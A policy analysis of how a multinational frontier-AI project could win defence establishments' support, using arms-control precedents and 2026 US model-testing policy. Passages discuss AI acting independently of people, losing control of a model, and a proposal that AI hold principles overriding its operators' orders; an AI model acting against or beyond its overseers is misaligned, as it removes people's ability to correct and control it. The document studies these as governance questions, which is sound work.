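A new model may be able to break into systems that were safe the day before. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to need special handling. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not require developers to get a licence, but later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

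In May, a testing centre in the Commerce Department agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments (Nextgov, 2026, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*). Digital Policy Alert adds that developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. By August the NSA wanted access to "all" models, according to its deputy director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

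Little of this is public. The White House finished the rules for voluntary testing in August but still had not released them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gizmodo reports that officials, including the national cyber director, told the Commerce centre to stop publishing its reports.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the United States had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This is a stated objection to sharing frontier models early, even with a close ally, though it came from the White House rather than a defence agency. The administration dropped the request within weeks (The Straits Times, 2026,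 *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*), so it was evidently willing to accept the risk.

The American reason is sensible, and every member of a joint project could give it. If a new model can get into a country's military networks, that country will want to fix them before anyone else tries to get in. If each member tested the model in secret on its own computers, nobody could check whether it was also using the model to look for holes in its partners' networks. Testing it together would show the partners which defences had failed. Even if a member only asked to delay a release, the others could guess that the model had found something serious.

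Taking turns wouldn't work either. If each of nine founders had 30 days alone with every new model, the last would wait eight months, and by then anyone might be able to download an open-weight model just as good at hacking.

Members could instead all start testing on the same day, test for the same fixed period and report nothing. Since the period would not depend on what they found, its length would reveal nothing. They would still have to trust one another not to use the time for attacks, and a country with a small cyber agency might not finish its repairs in time.

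Coe and Vaynman suggest another option, a neutral monitor that sees everything but reports only whether a state has complied. This works only if both sides think the monitor is impartial and safe from spies. The American testing centre would struggle to fill this role. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

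### The inspections the United States refused in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspectors. In 1995, states began negotiating a protocol to the convention requiring governments to declare certain laboratories and plants, accept some visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft.

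He said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons. He also said it would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the inspections would have revealed too much to be safe while still being too weak to catch cheats. American officials also feared that the protocol would undermine export controls on sensitive equipment.

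Critics, including the Federation of American Scientists, replied that American negotiators had helped weaken the inspections they now called useless. European allies thought the draft imperfect but worth having.

Six weeks later, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) disclosed in the New York Times that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from parts anyone could buy. Officials said that the work was defensive and legal, and that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. Critics thought other countries would have seen the projects as evidence of a weapons programme.

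The national security fear was therefore genuine, but outsiders could not have judged it in July because they didn't know what the United States was protecting. The claim about business secrets was easier to test. Britain had held practice inspections at some of its own sites in the 1990s and concluded that a host could protect commercial secrets by controlling what inspectors saw. A government that doubts a similar claim about data centres could ask for the same kind of trial, with friendly inspectors writing down everything they work out.

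## Choosing terms that defence establishments might accept

A joint AI project would depend on American companies even more than the biological weapons protocol depended on American laboratories. Its drafters therefore need to know how defence and intelligence agencies could lead the United States to reject it, as it rejected the protocol in 2001, and which terms have persuaded those agencies before.

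### How agencies can stop an agreement

An agency cannot veto a treaty by itself, but it can advise the country's leader not to sign, testify against ratification, withhold the facts that others need to judge the treaty, or fail to carry it out.

A leader can overrule military advice but can seldom keep the disagreement private. American law lets any member of the Joint Chiefs take a recommendation to Congress after telling the defence secretary, so senators will probably find out if a president ignores the chiefs. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents can block it if all 100 vote.

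Even the chiefs' support may not be enough. In 1999 their chairman, General Henry Shelton, testified that they backed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, as long as it came with a package of safeguards. The Senate rejected it anyway, with 48 votes for and 51 against, as the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* recounts. In a hearing published by the U.S. Senate, an opponent of the treaty listed four former CIA directors and two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs who were against it. So a government that wants to ratify a joint project has to persuade retired officials as well as serving ones. (Washington could avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, but it would still need Congress to provide money and change the export laws.)

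Soldiers have spoken out against joint projects elsewhere too. In 1954 the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 against the European Defence Community, which would have merged the armed forces of six countries. Marshal Alphonse Juin, France's most senior soldier, had publicly attacked the plan and lost his posts for it. Gaullists and Communists had their own reasons to vote against it, so Juin probably didn't decide the result. In China, by contrast, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and outsiders wouldn't learn what the armed forces had advised.

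Classification lets an agency make a claim that few people can check. The secret biodefence projects of 2001 are one example, and the Joint Chiefs' 1963 statement on a nuclear test ban is another. Government historians have since published the statement, but the public version still omits the bomb sizes at which the chiefs thought the Soviet Union was ahead. An agency assessing a joint AI project could likewise classify the results of its model tests, and legislators would then have to take its word for what the country would lose.

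After ratification, the project would need the agencies to give foreign staff security clearances, share test results and move their work to new systems. The agencies could obstruct it just by being slow. Outsiders would struggle to tell deliberate delay from genuine difficulty, as the American search for an alternative to landmines showed.

### The landmine treaty of 1997

In 1994, President Clinton called for the elimination of antipersonnel landmines. Two years later, Canada started the Ottawa process, a negotiation to get a ban signed by the end of 1997. The United States attended only as an observer and argued that the UN's Conference on Disarmament was the right place for talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*.

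In July 1997, US military leaders publicly opposed a bill that would have stopped funding for new deployments of anti-personnel landmines from 2000. The chairman and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, all the service chiefs and nine commanders of joint forces wrote to the Senate against it. Kozaryn (1997), in *Military Leaders Oppose Bill Outlawing Anti-personnel Land*, reports that they wanted to keep self-destructing mines until they had a capable replacement. In a separate letter, 24 retired generals cited studies suggesting that casualties might rise by as much as 35% without such mines.

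Human Rights Watch (1997) and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation argued from the American military's own archives that antipersonnel mines were not essential to defending South Korea or protecting American soldiers. Clinton could have overruled the chiefs on these grounds, but only by accepting advocacy groups' reading of military records over the unanimous view of his commanders.

In August 1997, President Clinton sent a team to the final negotiations in Oslo on a treaty to ban antipersonnel mines. In The White House's *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997), he said the team had insisted on two provisions. One was time to phase out antipersonnel mines, including those in Korea, where 37,000 American troops and their allies faced a North Korean army of a million. The other was permission to keep American antitank mines, whose design did not fit the treaty's exception for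 other countries' antitank systems. The Institute for Policy Studies describes a package of five amendments, including an exception for Korea, an optional nine-year delay and a way to opt out. The Americans insisted on the whole package, and the other governments rejected it.

On 17 September Clinton said he would not sign, because the safety of American troops was "a line that I simply cannot cross". He also thanked the chiefs for changing their position three times to bring an agreement closer, but these concessions were not enough for the governments in Oslo. Time's *No Clean Sweep for Mines* reported that Clinton had pressed the Pentagon hard to endorse the treaty but felt unable to defy the chiefs' united opposition, and that the Senate would never have ratified the treaty against their advice. This is good evidence that the chiefs decided the outcome, although Clinton may also have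 been convinced by their argument about Korea.

Clinton told the Pentagon to develop alternatives by 2003, and by 2006 for Korea. In May 1998 his national security adviser, Sandy Berger, promised that the United States would sign by 2006 if it succeeded in "identifying and fielding suitable alternatives", according to a letter quoted by the Heritage Foundation, which opposed signing. The Pentagon would develop the alternatives and also have a large say in whether they were suitable. In 2004 the Bush administration dropped the goal of joining.

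Later presidents alternately tightened and loosened American policy. In December 2025 Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let American forces use the mines anywhere in the world. In his memo, quoted in the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, he called them a "force multiplier", much as the chiefs had called them a "combat multiplier" 28 years earlier.

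Britain, France and Germany signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997, and more than 160 states eventually joined. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that five members bordering or close to Russia gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving. The treaty could work without the United States because each member destroyed its own mines, but an American-led AI project could not start if the Pentagon persuaded the president to stay out.

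The American demands came in the last weeks of negotiation, when the other governments had little reason to reopen the text. It would be better to ask defence ministries for their conditions before the members agree a draft. If they ask for time to find a substitute, the treaty should set a fixed date and let somebody other than the current user decide whether the substitute is good enough.

### Leaving military AI out of the agreement

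The easiest way to satisfy a defence ministry is to exempt its work from the rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The European Commission's original proposal exempted only military systems. National governments added defence and national security during the negotiations, which widened the exemption to intelligence services and some police work.

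The word "exclusively" limits this exemption. If a company sells the same model to banks and to an army, the Act still covers the civilian product, so the army may get a model that its developer has tested under European rules. But the Act doesn't control what the army does with it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed that day. The convention excludes matters of national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. An intelligence agency therefore remains subject to human rights law but not to the convention's specific duties.

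In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI. Both were limited to the "non-military domain" and passed without a vote. The United States and China supported each other's resolutions, but in February 2026 both countries declined to join a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. Excluding military use seems to make agreement easier, though the resolutions weren't binding and the American government had changed by the time of the summit.

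Someone also has to decide which activities are exempt. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments could not escape EU privacy law by ordering telephone companies to hand over bulk data for national security. The AI Act's exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", which looks like an attempt to prevent a similar ruling about contractors. A defence ministry would want the same wording in a treaty on a joint project. The other members would worry that a government could use that wording to exempt any AI company with a defence contract.

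### Keeping separate national facilities

Members of a shared system can also keep their own military facilities outside it, as Intelsat's members did in the agreement they signed in 1971. Under Article III, reproduced by e-archiv.li, Intelsat's main aim was to provide a commercial service open to all areas of the world without discrimination. Article XIV required a member that wanted separate satellites for international public telephone traffic to consult the others first, to avoid doing Intelsat significant economic harm. But according to the text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, the agreement did not apply to separate facilities "solely for national security purposes".

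The United States had been launching military communications satellites since 1966, and Britain launched its first in 1969. Both programmes continued under the Intelsat agreement, and Intelsat still built its commercial network. Military satellites took no telephone traffic away from Intelsat and didn't make its service more dangerous, so exempting them did little harm to the other members.

MacAskill took Intelsat as a model but left out this clause. Adding it to his draft treaty would answer many of the Pentagon's objections. It would also let any member train a frontier model of any size in a military data centre, which the plan's approval rule is meant to control. The word "solely" in the clause would at least keep the large commercial data centres under the treaty's rules, but the government-owned centres that the Pentagon wants under AI Arsenal would be exempt.

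Euratom, the European atomic energy community founded in 1957, based its limit on inspections on the stage of work rather than the building. It owns the fissile material that its inspectors monitor, and members have the right to use it. Article 84 of the treaty bars inspectors from following material for defence once a state has begun "specially" processing it for that purpose, or has stored it at a military site afterwards. Jean Monnet, who had campaigned for the community, wanted members to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes, but the French government insisted on keeping the right to build a bomb. France tested one in February 1960.

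Inspectors still check civilian plants in France, so the Euratom treaty's military exemption did not destroy the civilian system. But the exemption widened in 2005, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a British navy research reactor that the treaty did not apply to military uses of nuclear energy at all, even though its safety articles contained no explicit exception for them.

A joint AI project could draw the same line as Euratom by monitoring model weights until a member moves a copy onto a military network and starts adapting it. The other members would know that a copy had left but not what the military did with it. The comparison with Euratom fails after that because a member could copy the weights as often as it liked, whereas plutonium in a bomb is no longer available for anything else.

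The partners in the International Space Station gave each government even more discretion. In 1987 the Pentagon insisted on keeping the option of military research aboard, which alarmed the European, Canadian and Japanese partners. Article 9 of the partners' 1998 agreement, which Russia also signed, lets the partner that provides a part of the station decide whether a proposed use of that part is "for peaceful purposes". A partner can't use this right to stop another from drawing on the station's shared resources, such as electricity.

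The American military has flown experiments on the International Space Station, and the partnership that runs it has survived several serious quarrels with Russia. Few governments risked much by joining, though, because a crewed laboratory in a known orbit is a poor place for secret military work.

For a joint AI project, the ban on withholding shared resources may be the more useful half of the rule. An ally that disapproved of an American war could refuse to let the Pentagon use chips on its territory, but would have to keep supplying the common model and its updates. Combined with a local copy or reserved compute, the ban would remove much of the danger of a cutoff, though it would also make MacAskill's kill switches largely ineffective.

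### What the Joint Chiefs got for supporting the test ban

A government can also compensate its military for what a treaty takes away. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they could still test underground. A state could leave with three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country".

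The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told defence secretary Robert McNamara that an earlier draft of the test ban treaty was not in the national interest. They thought the Soviet Union could secretly run tests too small to detect, while the United States would lose weapons it was about to develop. They objected to any treaty that banned tests this small. The negotiators removed much of that objection by allowing underground tests.

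When the final draft of the test ban treaty arrived, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set criteria for judging it before they looked at the terms. *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists three. The Soviet Union must not have an important lead that the treaty would prevent the United States from overcoming, successful cheating must not seriously change the military balance, and withdrawal must be simple. If the treaty failed either of the first two criteria, it had to bring enough advantages elsewhere to compensate.

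The chiefs acknowledged that the treaty fell short. They concluded that the United States could not catch up with the Soviet Union in very large bombs, while the Soviet Union could probably catch up in small ones by testing underground. But they thought cheating would matter little to the overall balance. They also hoped the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons and widen the split between Moscow and Beijing, and judged these political gains large enough to offset the technical losses. In 1946 the chiefs had thought even 99% effective inspection inadequate, but by 1963 a small evasion worried them less because the United States had a huge arsenal.

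They made their support conditional on four safeguards:

- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could keep good scientists
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

None of the safeguards was in the treaty, so Moscow didn't have to agree to them. The chiefs worried most that the treaty would produce "euphoria" and that Western countries would stop spending on defence. The safeguards committed the government to keep spending.

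On 10 September Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that included the safeguards. The Congressional Research Service considers these instrumental in winning over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and with him the Senate. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. A later memorandum published by the State Department describes plans for new underground testing methods and more intelligence work, so the administration evidently took its promises seriously.

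These safeguards didn't all last. In 1976 President Ford weakened the promise to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and in 1993 Congress banned spending on it. By then it was expensive and hardly anyone wanted it. In the 1999 debate on the comprehensive test ban, Senator Joe Biden pointed out that a president's policy statement could not bind later presidents, and proposed putting the ban's safeguards into the Senate's resolution of approval. A defence ministry asked to give up control of frontier AI would probably want its compensation written into law from the start.

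The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended American and Soviet atmospheric testing and the fallout it caused, but the two countries kept competing in weapons. About two thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after 1963. The National Security Archive concludes that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. In 1971, Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said the tests had made the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles far more effective than they might otherwise have been.

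An AI package on this model could pay for national research, keep skilled engineers in government, improve intelligence on rivals' training runs, and keep the country able to restart its own frontier training. Restarting would require chips, which go out of date quickly if they sit idle. The government could rent them to civilian users under a contract that let it take them back at short notice. But if the national research included frontier training, the package would repeat the result of the test ban, and the most important competition would continue under a different name.

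Better defence of civilian computers would be a safer form of compensation. It would make up for some of the advantage that the NSA lost by sharing a model, without creating a second frontier programme.

### The 2026 understandings between Trump and Xi

Governments can also restrict how armed forces use AI without restricting its development. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with another exchange due by November. The official fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also announced a channel between the two governments for AI "incidents". Both sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

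The published wording does not define "incident" or set out a duty to report one. An incident could be an AI system attacking a foreign network without orders, the theft of a model, or a drone firing by mistake. A channel is also useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon.

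On 19 November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding on military AI in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing its scope in three different ways: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

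A requirement that a human be "involved" in strikes could lead to very different rules. In the war with Iran, American forces struck about 340 targets a day. If a human had to approve each strike, a single officer working around the clock would have had just over four minutes per target. If the rule covered only the launch of a major operation, one decision on the first day would have been enough, and software could have chosen the targets after that. Involvement might also mean studying the evidence or only pressing a button.

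*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. It would be hard to check in any case, because an outsider who sees a missile can't tell who or what chose the target. Presidents Biden and Xi set a narrower precedent in November 2024, when they stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement covers only one kind of decision, which involves far fewer people and systems.

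The Pentagon would give up very little unless the understanding were read in the strictest way. Its policy already requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and Admiral Cooper had said that humans would make the final decision to shoot. The understanding also did not limit competition between the United States and China. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead.

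### The cost of exempting military training

An exemption for armed forces weakens the project only slightly if it covers just how they use a model, but much more if it also lets them train frontier models outside the project, even with much less compute.

Suppose a military programme keeps one fifth as much compute as the joint project has. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. The programme can match the level at which the project started once algorithms have improved fivefold. If its share of the project's compute is s and algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, this takes

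t = ln(1/s) / ln(g) years

With s = 1/5 and g = 6, t is 0.90 years, or about 11 months. The project will have advanced further by then. If the shares stay the same and the project and the military programme use the same algorithms, the military programme remains about 11 months behind.

| Military programme's compute, relative to the project's | Delay if algorithms improve sixfold a year | Delay if they improve threefold a year |
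| --- | --- | --- |
| One half | 5 months | 8 months |
| One fifth | 11 months | 18 months |
| One twentieth | 20 months | 33 months |
| One hundredth | 31 months | 50 months |

This assumes the programme has access to the improvements. If it had to rely on its own researchers and they only doubled efficiency each year, it would need about 28 months to reach the project's starting level and would keep falling further behind. The project could try to keep its methods secret, but governments would send staff to it and expect them to come home with useful knowledge. If the exempt programme could also copy the project's weights, it would have no delay.

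The delay limits how long the project can hold back for safety. The project might discover a dangerous ability and postpone training a stronger model. If algorithms keep improving elsewhere, an exempt programme with a fifth of the project's compute could catch up in 11 months and then go further without the project's approval. To keep exempt programmes from catching up during a two-year pause, they would have to be limited to about 3% (1/36) of the project's compute.

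Other members would want the same exemption. If each of the nine founders in the Forethought plan kept a fifth as much compute as the project, their military programmes together would have 1.8 times as much as the project. Most of the allies probably couldn't afford this, but the treaty would allow it. A limit on the combined compute of all exempt programmes would prevent this, though the founders would then have to divide the allowance among themselves.

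A better compromise would be to exempt running and fine-tuning models, but not large training runs. Each defence ministry could run its own copy of the model on its own computers, decide what to use it for and keep its queries secret. It would still have to declare any training run above the common threshold and get approval for it, but would not have to disclose the training data. A military data centre full of chips for running models could also train one, so the members would need some way of checking the data centre's size, such as the limit on electricity supply.

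The Pentagon might still refuse, because it wants to train on classified data at national scale and would need other governments' approval for its largest runs. But this compromise would limit the dispute to a few very large runs, which outsiders have the best chance of detecting.

| Kind of term | Objections it answers | Objections it leaves | How much of the joint project's purpose survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
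| Full exemption | Foreign inspection and foreign votes on military use | Dependence on the project, if it becomes the only source of frontier models | Rules for civilian AI survive, but members can train dangerous models outside them |
| Separate national facilities | Exposure of queries and data, and sudden cutoff if the facility has its own copy | Theft of the weights, and partners finding the same software flaws | Most of it if only running and tuning are exempt. If training is exempt too, about 11 months' lead over a programme with a fifth of the compute |
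| Compensation | Fear of falling behind if the treaty fails or a rival cheats | Loss of day-to-day control, and promises that later governments can drop | Most of it if the money goes to defence and monitoring, little if it pays for national frontier training |
| Limits on use | Loss of national models, and foreign control over training | Doubt whether a rival is complying, and dispute over what the words mean | Almost none, because each state goes on developing AI alone, though members could add such limits to a joint project |

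## Comparing those losses with the dangers of keeping AI national

A defence ministry has to weigh what it would give up in a joint project against how much the project would reduce the dangers of states continuing to develop frontier AI separately. If it counts only the losses, every joint project will look bad. An allied project would reduce those dangers much less than one that included China.

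### What a joint project could make safer

States that fear falling behind are likely to use AI before they have tested it properly. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that the agency must not wait for "a risk-free approach" and has to be aggressive. Ratcliffe is mainly worried about China, so an allied project would ease this pressure only if it gave its members a longer lead.

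Pooling compute would lengthen the lead a little. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, 25% more compute equals about six weeks of progress (ln 1.25 / ln 6 = 0.12 years). Halving the rival's compute would set it back nearly five months. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could therefore probably contribute more by withholding chips and chipmaking equipment from China than by adding data centres of their own, and they could withhold them without a joint project.

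Merging programmes would leave fewer places where developers could lose control of a model and be unable to stop or correct it. As an invented example, suppose four American and two Chinese programmes each have an independent 3% chance of losing control. The chance that at least one does so is about 17%. If merged programmes are no riskier than the originals, combining the American ones lowers the chance to about 9%, and combining all six into a single worldwide project lowers it to 3%. The benefit is smaller if the programmes use similar methods and would make the same mistakes.

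Washington could get the drop from 17% to 9% without allies, by merging the American companies' work. Few allies have frontier programmes to merge. So this part of the security case supports a project with China, or a national American project, more than an allied one.

In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that racing to beat adversaries could increase the dangers of uncontrolled AI and of a few people gaining too much power. He suggests a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries, governed by several states. He also thinks treaties could reassure nuclear-armed authoritarian governments that fear losing the race. His network would spread power more widely than a single project, but it would keep several programmes running, and any of them might lose control of its AI.

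A rival that has a vote in the project and access to its models has less reason to attack its data centres or steal its weights. A project limited to allies would not reduce China's reasons to do either, and might strengthen them if the project pulled ahead.

### The argument that a race defeats itself

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. These people have some influence. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions hold, a race is extremely dangerous for the states taking part.

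The first danger of keeping AI national is war. A decisive advantage would have to include the ability to defeat a nuclear power's retaliation, so a rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The rival might use cyber attacks or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. Chinese strategists write about "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on China and the United States remaining vulnerable to each other. An American superintelligence could end that mutual vulnerability.

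Katzke and Futerman see three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no rival to race against. The leading state might hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project of this size. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either. If the rival can steal the weights, the leader gains little from racing, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

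Katzke and Futerman's empirical evidence for war comes from a game that Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described in 2024, drawing on what facilitators had observed in 43 sessions over four years. Teams played governments and AI companies, and the two report that teams that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The repeated outcome is worth knowing about, but the designers had built in the possibility of radically transformative AI, players faced none of the real consequences of war, and the facilitators were not running a controlled experiment. A ministry therefore can't use the game to estimate how likely war is.

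The history of nuclear weapons suggests that rivals are more likely to steal and imitate than to attack. Stalin responded to the Manhattan Project with spies and a bomb programme. In 1969 Soviet officials sounded out Washington about a possible strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack. Neither case is a full test, because Soviet leaders did not expect to be left permanently defenceless in either one.

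The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is. They argue that if AI improved slowly, rivals would keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Gaining one therefore requires very fast improvement, which would leave engineers the least time to develop ways to control the AI. This seems right, and it applies to a joint project too. But a joint project with no close competitor could stop without being overtaken.

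Even a state that avoided war and kept control of its AI might lose its democracy. Whoever ran the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country and could attempt a coup. A defence ministry is poorly placed to assess this danger because it would be assessing itself. Katzke and Futerman think the AI would need principles that override its operators' orders, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Someone would still have to choose those principles, and agreement could be difficult, since the Pentagon and Anthropic couldn't agree on two contract clauses.

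One of their examples shows how a government could accept most of this and still race. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival goes ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

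Holding back would become the safer choice if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%, or if going ahead carried a large enough risk of war. If w is the chance that going ahead causes a ruinous war, the total risk of going ahead is w + (1 − w) × 0.1, which passes 20% once w is above about 11%. The argument therefore depends on how a ministry rates the danger of war, for which the evidence is weakest.

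The danger of a war over data centres also depends on AI arriving as a sudden leap. The American lead of perhaps six months has not made China helpless, which suggests that AI is spreading gradually so far. If that continues, a race is less likely to cause such a war, but the agencies also have less reason to fear losing a decisive lead, because there may not be one.

Katzke and Futerman propose a treaty against building superintelligence rather than a joint project to build it. China might see the Forethought plan as much like the race they warn against, since it could join only as a minority investor. A ministry that cites their argument in favour of the plan must therefore explain why China wouldn't see the plan that way.

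### Whether rivals would rather hold back

The two authors call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to winning alone and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Inspections can help solve a trust dilemma by showing each side that the other is holding back, but in a prisoner's dilemma they are useful only if someone also punishes cheating.

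The paper infers the preference for restraint from the dangers of a race and doesn't measure it. Some American leaders don't seem to share it. On 5 December Ratcliffe argued that whoever wins today's technology race will lead tomorrow's world, according to enikos.gr's *CIA* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the Associated Press. A government that believes this may prefer winning to restraint, even if it knows the other side has stopped.

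China's preferences are harder to determine. ChinaTechNews reported private interest in AI arms control among Chinese officials, but we can't tell from private conversations whether they fear AI itself or want to slow the country leading in AI.

China may not be racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story of such a race. If he is right, China would lose little by holding back for now, and the main American reason for racing is mistaken. But the same work warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

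The Biological Weapons Convention is a bad precedent. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972. It then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too, so this might still have been a trust dilemma in which trust failed. Either way, American restraint didn't lead the Soviet Union to hold back, and the treaty had no inspectors who could have reassured either side.

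Bengio wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable way to check compliance with an AI treaty. Katzke and Futerman consider rough checks sufficient. Those checks would satisfy a government that already wanted restraint, but probably not one that agreed with Ratcliffe.

They also think a treaty might need little enforcement, because fear of the conflict that a secret project would cause could be enough to deter governments from starting one. But the treaty would then work only while governments believe that a violation could lead to war, so some of the danger remains.

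### What security officials and analysts say

AFP's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that Ratcliffe made his "digital nuclear weapons" comparison in June. When he repeated it in December, he said nuclear weapons had given the United States a strategic advantage for decades. He concluded that the country must stay ahead of China, but admitted that Beijing had narrowed the gap in some areas. In 1946, the Joint Chiefs drew a different lesson from real nuclear weapons and wanted international control because they feared attack.

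The comparison has limits besides AI's private ownership. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that most scholars don't call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many uses, though they agree it could include an arms race in military applications. When a technology has many uses and the race to develop it has no clear finish, a government has less reason to stake everything on winning.

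On the same day in December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, reached almost the opposite conclusion. "No nation can make this exponential tech safe alone," she told the Doha Forum in Qatar, according to Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). She expected AI to start improving itself soon and feared that its abilities would grow beyond human control. MI6 is also tracking the danger that rogue actors will use AI to make chemical and biological weapons or to attack the cryptography that protects the world economy. A serving intelligence chief was therefore saying in public that national control is not enough, although she did not propose a joint project.

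Jim Mitre of RAND sorted the dangers into five problems in his March 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. He did not assess joint projects, but his list is useful for judging them.

| Mitre's problem | How a joint project might help | Why it might not |
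| --- | --- | --- |
| A sudden "wonder weapon", such as a devastating first cyber strike | Members would be less likely to surprise one another | A state outside could still build one |
| A broad shift in the military balance | Members would start with similar models | Some armed forces would still adapt faster |
| AI that teaches amateurs to make dangerous weapons | The strongest models would have common safeguards | Open-weight models catch up within months |
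| AI that acts independently of people | There would be fewer programmes and less haste | The project could lose control of its own model |
| A race that triggers a war | Rivals that joined would have less reason to race | An allied project might make the race faster |

A project that included China would do best on the last two problems, where an allied project is weakest. Mitre recommended that the government learn more about the technology, try out military uses, and plan for emergencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. Those trials would also make agencies rely more on AI, and so make them more reluctant to share it.

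Nobody appears to have published a survey asking defence or intelligence officials about joint AI projects. The nearest large survey, cited by Bengio, covers nearly 3,000 researchers who had published machine learning papers. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This shows that concern is common among people who build these systems, but not that they think a joint project would help. Experts in machine learning also have no special knowledge of how governments behave.

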